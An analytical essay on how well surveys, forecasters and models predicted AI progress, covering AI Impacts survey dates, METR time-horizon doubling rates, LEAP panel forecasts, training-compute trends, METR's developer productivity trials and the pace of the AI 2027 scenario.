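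The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the December 2024 wave, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An OpenAI system solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By late November, the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, had also been solved. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the problems that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI.

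The respondents expected the mathematics milestone to take about 29 years, and it took 21 months. A median alone has no range, but the survey's other forecasts suggest roughly what the range would have been. In 2023, the 10% date for every task was 4 years away and the 50% date was 24 years away, a ratio of one to six. With the same ratio, the 10% date for the mathematics milestone would have been in late 2029. The milestone would then have arrived about three years before the start of an 80% range, so the forecast probably missed.

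Hardly anyone did better. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and expected faster progress than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

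The 2023 respondents also misjudged which kinds of work would be hard. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Brune and van Erven say AI-generated research-level proofs are now common, so the theorem milestone has also come early, at least if it allows humans to choose what to prove.

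In 2023, respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028, building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. They thought AI would more likely than not be able to do 33 of the 39 tasks on the list within ten years, including folding laundry and writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a real one by a star such as Taylor Swift.

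Later surveys also suggest that the 2016 respondents underestimated how long many practical tasks would take. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with the later waves and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 of them. The dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later, while the dates for AI researchers and human-level AI moved earlier.

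But the count of 15 probably exaggerates how slow progress was. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, including any that AI might already have achieved. The 2023 list still included writing simple Python programs and good high-school history essays, which GPT-4 could already do. Respondents state how many years remain, or how likely the task is within the next ten years, so the pooled date is always in the future. If the 2016 respondents had expected a task by 2021 and AI achieved it in 2020, the 2023 survey would still produce a date of 2024 or later, and the task would appear to have been delayed.

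### Why surveys differ by decades

The 2023 survey contains defensible arrival dates of 2047, 2073 and 2116. Grace and colleagues list medians of 2043 from Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, and 2039 from the forecasting website Metaculus, both from 2023. The Metaculus median had fallen to 2031 by 2025. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

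Definitions account for part of the disagreement. High-level machine intelligence must do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The survey's tasks include wiring a house, so an AI that outperformed every scientist and programmer but had no capable robot body would not qualify. The Metaculus question is about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, which could happen long before machines are cheaper than people for all manual work. Because AGI has no standard definition, the similarity between LEAP's date of 2050 and the 2023 survey's date of 2047 doesn't show that the two groups agree, or that expectations stayed the same in between.

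Forecasts also depend on who answers. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to American adults and to employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. Over half of the employees, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress. Researchers who publish at conferences are a broader group, but only 7.6% of those surveyed in 2023 had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

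Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. People close to the technology did better in this comparison, but it covers only short-term forecasts from a period of unusually fast progress. They might do worse at forecasting dates decades away, or if progress slowed.

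A survey records opinion at one moment, but forecasters may use its results for years. The median of 2060 was 14 months old when the 2047 figure replaced it. AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers when they were 21 months old, and in that same month AI progress in mathematics outpaced the respondents' forecast.

Someone who needs a single arrival date for a model therefore has to choose a definition, a group, a framing and a pooling method. Most people who cite the survey choose the earlier of its two headline dates, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. AI Impacts also reported only the date for tasks in its first summary of the 2022 wave, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, but acknowledged there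 that leaving out the much later answers about occupations biased the result.

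## Did measured AI capability stay within the forecast ranges?

AI systems mostly did better on tests than forecasters expected, and in several cases the result fell outside the stated range. In many of the best-known surprises, the median forecast was too low, but forecasters had given the actual result a reasonable chance. People who followed AI closely were fairly accurate on most of the tests they forecast for 2025.

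Test results matter more to recent forecasting models than to older ones such as Cotra's. Lifland and Jurkovic's model and its successor extrapolate the time horizon, so any error in that trend also affects the arrival date they forecast. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

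### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a logistic curve fitted to the results predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

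chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and *b* = 1, the system has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people. The human times are for newcomers to the task, such as freelancers who have never seen the code. Someone who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, unlike much ordinary work.

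The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A larger set of tasks later narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. Two of the tests were MMLU and MATH, a collection of competition math problems. A year later, both results were outside the forecast intervals. The best MATH score was 50.3%.

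The forecasts missed partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecaster's distribution could be. In the discussion of Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, one participant thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have been inside their 90% range without this limit. But they thought the MATH result would very probably have been above their 95th percentile anyway.

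Hypermind collected new forecasts until August 2022. This time the MATH result was inside the forecast range, but the MMLU result was again far outside, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*. Metaculus forecasters did better overall, even though Hypermind's had an extra month of information.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held the same year, forecast results on both tests and on QuALITY, which measures understanding of long passages. They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

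| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. A 90% range leaves 5% on each side, so the result came before their range began. The experts gave it 8.6%, which puts it inside a 90% range but outside an 80% range. If the other percentages are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, all three scores were inside both groups' 90% ranges, but the MATH and MMLU scores would be outside the superforecasters' 80% ranges.

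The table shows one result outside one group's 90% range and several medians that were too low. All four errors were in the same direction, but general progress in language models contributed to every result.

Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions.

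### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the best AI test scores of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Skill | Median forecast | Result |
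|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected developers to optimize their models for the test and scores to rise quickly toward the maximum.

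Other forecasters overestimated progress. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) had only 15 forecasters, and the middle half of the community's distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%. The result was about 41%, well below that range. But a 50% range should miss half the time, so this miss is weak evidence that the forecasters were overconfident.

The AI Digest group was much less accurate about revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. As with the tournament's cost forecasts, part of the error came from an outdated baseline. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's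 growth factor to the correct baseline gives about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for about half the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a largely fixed group of people for new forecasts every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy experts, as well as 60 superforecasters and members of the public.

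LEAP's published medians don't show how much uncertainty there is in the forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A result far above the median may therefore still be inside many experts' ranges.

In a late-2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert forecast was clearly too low, but the top quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

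A reader of that article pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, the sampling error is about 12 percentage points, and picking the best of many models favors a lucky one. But the 33% score was not a fluke, since Todd gives 53% as the best score by the end of 2025.

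LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July. Some reported figures for OpenAI later turned out to include more sales through partners than the company's own accounting did. The total still exceeds the forecast, because Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September and The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI at about $50 billion in late November.

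### Todd's own ranges

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and in October 2026 he checked the medians and intervals of five of his forecasts against what had happened.

| Quantity | Todd's median | Latest value he gives | Inside his range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 | no, too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% at end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 | no, too low |
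| 80% time horizon | 6 hours at end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 | on track |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 | yes |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion at end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | on track, possibly too high |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years early. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7%, which was above the median forecast but not a miss, because it was inside Todd's range.

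Whether two misses out of five is a poor result depends on the probability attached to the ranges. With five independent 90% ranges, the chance of two or more misses is about 8%. With 50% ranges, it is about 81%, and two misses would be slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected. Todd's misses were related, though, because the same improvements in reasoning models helped with both mathematics and programming.

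The time horizon could become a third miss. Todd's range was about 5 to 9 hours, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives one extrapolation from a general capability index that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. If that figure is right, Todd's range was much too low here as well.

Todd says his forecasts were too low because the faster pace of progress since 2024 continued. In early 2025, he didn't know whether progress would stay that fast or return to its earlier pace, so he often chose a number halfway between the two.

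He also made an arithmetic mistake by treating an increase from 2% to 4% on a test as similar to one from 10% to 12%, since both are two percentage points. But if scores grow by a constant factor, the comparable increase is from 10% to 20%, because the system solves twice as many problems as before in both cases.

Scores can't double forever, so forecasters often use the odds instead, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At low scores, doubling the odds nearly doubles the score. Suppose a system starts at 2% and its odds double every six months. It will score about 4% after six months, 14% after eighteen months, 25% after two years and 84% after four. Someone who saw the first increase and added two points every six months would predict only 10% after two years. This mistake is most serious for new, difficult tests, on which most systems start near zero.

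### How fast does the time horizon double?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the source of METR's original estimate, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continued, the paper's 80% confidence interval for when AI could complete software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) was mid-2028 to mid-2030. The paper also noted that AI would reach that point by early 2027 if the faster trend since 2024 continued.

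In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods:

- Since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, although the calculation reused the old estimates for models from before 2023.
- Since 2023, it fell from 165 to 131 days, or 4.3 months.
- Since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89 days, or 2.9 months.

The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new task sets don't measure exactly the same thing.

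The new estimate for the period since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, so it isn't a miss when judged as a re-estimate. But 131 days is outside the interval of 162 to 223 days for the trend since 2019, so a forecaster who used that interval as a range for future growth would have been wrong.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 used a median doubling time of 5.5 months. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lowered his median to 4 months, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three reasons: METR's new trend was faster, newly tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters had looked more closely at the doubling times the existing data implied.

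These differences compound quickly. Over two years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 11, and one of four months multiplies it by 64:

2^(24/7) ≈ 11    2^(24/4) = 64

A five-hour horizon would grow to about 54 hours (a little over a week of human work) in the slower case and 320 hours (about two months) in the faster one. The model's old median of 5.5 months would multiply the horizon by 21, and Lifland's new median would multiply it by 40.

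At the same time, Kokotajlo changed a second input, the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he lowered it from three years of human work to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone shortens the forecast wait for an automated coder by about six months.

### Was the speed-up real?

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis, gives a similar doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That interval includes both new medians but not the old one of 5.5 months. However, the analysis treated the human task times as exact, which makes its intervals too narrow.

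*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human task times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

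The time-horizon scale may have made some progress look too fast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models progressed through this easier range between GPT-4 (a horizon of about 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour).

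But the horizon kept growing quickly after that. It rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve with Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's 95% interval, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling time of about five months, so the easy stretch can't explain the whole speed-up.

It is less certain that the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been increasing reinforcement learning from a small share of their computation, and could not keep up that rate once the share was large.

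### Forecasts of the time horizon

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Todd dates the milestone to April.

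This result was already close to the experts' median for the end of December, with more than seven months left, so the median was probably too low. But the result is still within the range, and only the final figure for 2026 can show whether the outcome fell outside it.

The experts seem to have expected the historical trend to hold for the rest of 2026 and then slow sharply. Their forecast for 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months, the historical rate. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours by about September 2027. The median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. Reaching it in mid-2030 would mean a doubling time of almost three years.

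In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. To grow from 5 to 40 hours in a year, the horizon would have to double every four months, the same pace that Kokotajlo chose as his median in April.

By early March, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That would be well above her range, which ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile and so left a 20% chance of a higher result. Her forecast looked too low even though she had placed third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey.

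Her forecast may be impossible to score. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, only five have been timed with people doing them, and the other times are estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

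The range Kwa and colleagues gave for when AI will complete month-long tasks can't be tested until later. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach a work month of 167 hours in about May 2027, a year before the range begins. If it doubles every seven months, the historical rate, it will reach 167 hours in about April 2028, just before the range begins. AI could therefore reach this level earlier than forecast even if growth slows to its historical rate.

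Naam argues that these horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He used a capability index to extrapolate horizons on METR's scale, then compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could come from the conversion between scales or from impossible tasks in the companies' data, and Naam discusses both objections.

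Despite this gap, the forecasts that were too low are still too low, because they were about METR's tasks. The gap does affect models that use the horizon to predict when AI will automate software engineering. If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it would be five doublings behind, a delay of about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026. If so, the horizon takes longer to double on real work than on METR's tasks, and the delay will keep increasing.

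## Which inputs came in slower than their ranges?

Progress has been slower than several well-known forecasts predicted. In 2018 OpenAI reported that training computation was doubling every 3.4 months, a pace that soon ended. In 2025 experts expected AI tools to save experienced programmers more than a third of their time, but the tools slowed them down. Events have also moved more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Hardly any of these forecasts had a range, though, so most were wrong as single values and don't strictly count as falling outside a stated range.

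### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the computation used in well-known training runs from 2012 on. The computation per run grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in October 2017. A line fitted to the data gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5 times a year. OpenAI aimed to estimate each run's computation to within a factor of 2 or 3, but gave no range for the growth rate.

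It was also careful about the future. It said the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, but that cost would eventually limit the trend. Its firmest claim was that nobody should be sure the growth would stop soon. Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined whether it could last.

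The trend stalled almost immediately. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, enough time for nine doublings, which would have multiplied the computation used in the largest run by about 550. But GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

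The gap is much larger over a longer period. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from there, it would have reached 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 50,000 times less. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run on the old trend would have cost about $25 trillion.

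Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems, several times as many as OpenAI had, and repeated the estimate for different periods.

| Estimate | Doubling time, months | Interval, months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 3.4 | none given | 11.5 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, same period | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 (95%) | 9.5 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2010–2022 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 (95%) | 4.4 |
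| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models, 2017–2022 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 (95%) | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 | 4.6–6.0 (90%) | 5 |

The second row nearly reproduces OpenAI's number, so OpenAI did not miscalculate. But the interval shows that a few dozen systems over five years give only a rough estimate of a growth rate. OpenAI did not publish that interval, but growth since 2020 has fallen inside it.

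A range for the slope wouldn't have corrected the extrapolation. Even with a doubling time of 6.2 months, the slow end, extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero gives a training run ten times as large as Grok 4's. The problem was starting from AlphaGo Zero, which was far larger than other systems of its time. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and GPT-3 about $4.6 million.

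They give two possible explanations for the steep early slope. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other, which they prefer, is that late in 2015 a few companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much computation as everyone else, and OpenAI fitted one line through both groups. A one-time jump near the end of a short record looks like fast growth. Suppose computation doubles every six months for five years, a factor of about 1,000, and the last system also uses 100 times as much computation as usual. The total increase is about 100,000-fold, and comparing the first system with the last gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

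Other researchers did use the 3.4-month doubling time as an input. In 2022 Lohn and Musser extrapolated it to estimate future training costs and correctly concluded that growth at that rate was unsustainable. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, but from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run doubled roughly every six months.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

The trend in training compute seemed to break again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Each earlier GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

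Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on expanding post-training on a smaller model. GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5 broke from OpenAI's own pattern more than from the industry trend, since Grok 4 had set a training compute record a month earlier. As Epoch had expected, OpenAI returned to larger runs with GPT-6. It used nearly 10^27 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, about what GPT-5 would have needed to follow the old pattern, so a run of that size came roughly a year late.

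### The developer trial

The clearest measurement of a slow input comes from a randomized trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

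The tasks took two hours on average. To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted

log(time) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + *c* × log(forecast time without AI)

and converted *b* to a percentage change, e^*b* − 1. The last term corrects for difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and without the correction they took 34% longer. With it they took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

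The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even after it slowed them down, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%, either of which would have made the programmers about 1.6 times as fast. None of the 54 machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

The experts gave single values, so although their error was large, there was no stated range for the result to fall outside. The spread between their guesses can't substitute for a range, because each expert may have been very uncertain about their own guess. But the result was beyond the guesses of all 54 experts, which shows that their beliefs had a common flaw.

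Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. AI lacked the unwritten knowledge the work required, and it was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most, so they did have some sense of where it was useful.

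Other ways of estimating the effect supported the result, and timing the work from screen recordings gave a similar slowdown. Lack of practice is harder to rule out as a cause. One programmer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to work faster with AI, but another programmer later reported having had over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks removes the apparent benefit.

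The experiment measured one unfavorable setting, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The error in the programmers' own impressions may matter more to forecasters than the slowdown, because many estimates of how much AI speeds up research come from asking people how much faster they work.

### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

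In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead quoted this result in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. Those numbers are the two central estimates converted to speeds (1/0.96 and 1/0.82), not the ends of an interval. The intervals run from 0.92 to 1.6 for the returning programmers and from 0.92 to 1.2 for the new ones. Both include 1, meaning no effect, and the first reaches the 1.6 that experts had forecast for the original trial.

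METR thinks both estimates are probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Both problems remove the people and tasks for which AI is most useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

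An independent reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Programmers probably held back tasks of this kind, so the result supports METR's suspicion, but the difference is small.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reached a much higher figure for Anthropic using a different method. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. In the first trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, even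 though they took longer, which is a reason to doubt that each line is as good and as concise as before.

The experts were therefore wrong about early 2025, but the measured slowdown was out of date within a year. A modeler who treated it as permanent would have underestimated later AI tools.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI progress month by month, so the AI Futures Project could later compare real progress with the scenario. A pace of 75% means that 16 months of real time brought 12 months of the scenario's progress. In early 2026 the project put the pace at about two-thirds. By August it had raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on which quantities it included and how it combined them. Real progress was then two to five months behind the scenario.

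The increase doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the AI Futures Project changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and started grading AI's help with research separately for public and internal models.

That help was well below the scenario's level, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began. The forecasters had started from the wrong value, as with the cost of training in the 2022 tournament, though this time it was too high. Their largest error was about public concern with AI, which did not grow in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They had also expected China's government to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026 and leading companies to be secure against skilled criminal groups, but they saw no sign of the merger and doubted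 that the companies' security was good enough.

Revenue, by contrast, was higher than *AI 2027* projected. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. He still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it describes a single path rather than a range. It follows the path its authors thought most likely, which is earlier than their medians. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year comes before the median. A forecaster with such a distribution thinks there is more than a 50% chance that reality will be slower than the most likely path.

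Lifland's model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found. A pace of 75% is slow for the scenario but not for his 2030 forecast.

### The jump that came late

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had thought that 2025 might bring very fast progress, such as a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing much larger training runs. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that no such jump had come. The horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. This faster pace could have reflected a single improvement from OpenAI's o3 model, followed by a return to the usual pace.

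He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% at the start of the year to 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it from 50% to 45%. The second change was smaller because steady progress also made him more confident that the trend would not soon flatten. One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

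Greenblatt hadn't attached a probability to the eight-hour horizon in August, so his disappointment can't count as a missed forecast. The delay was also short, as Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

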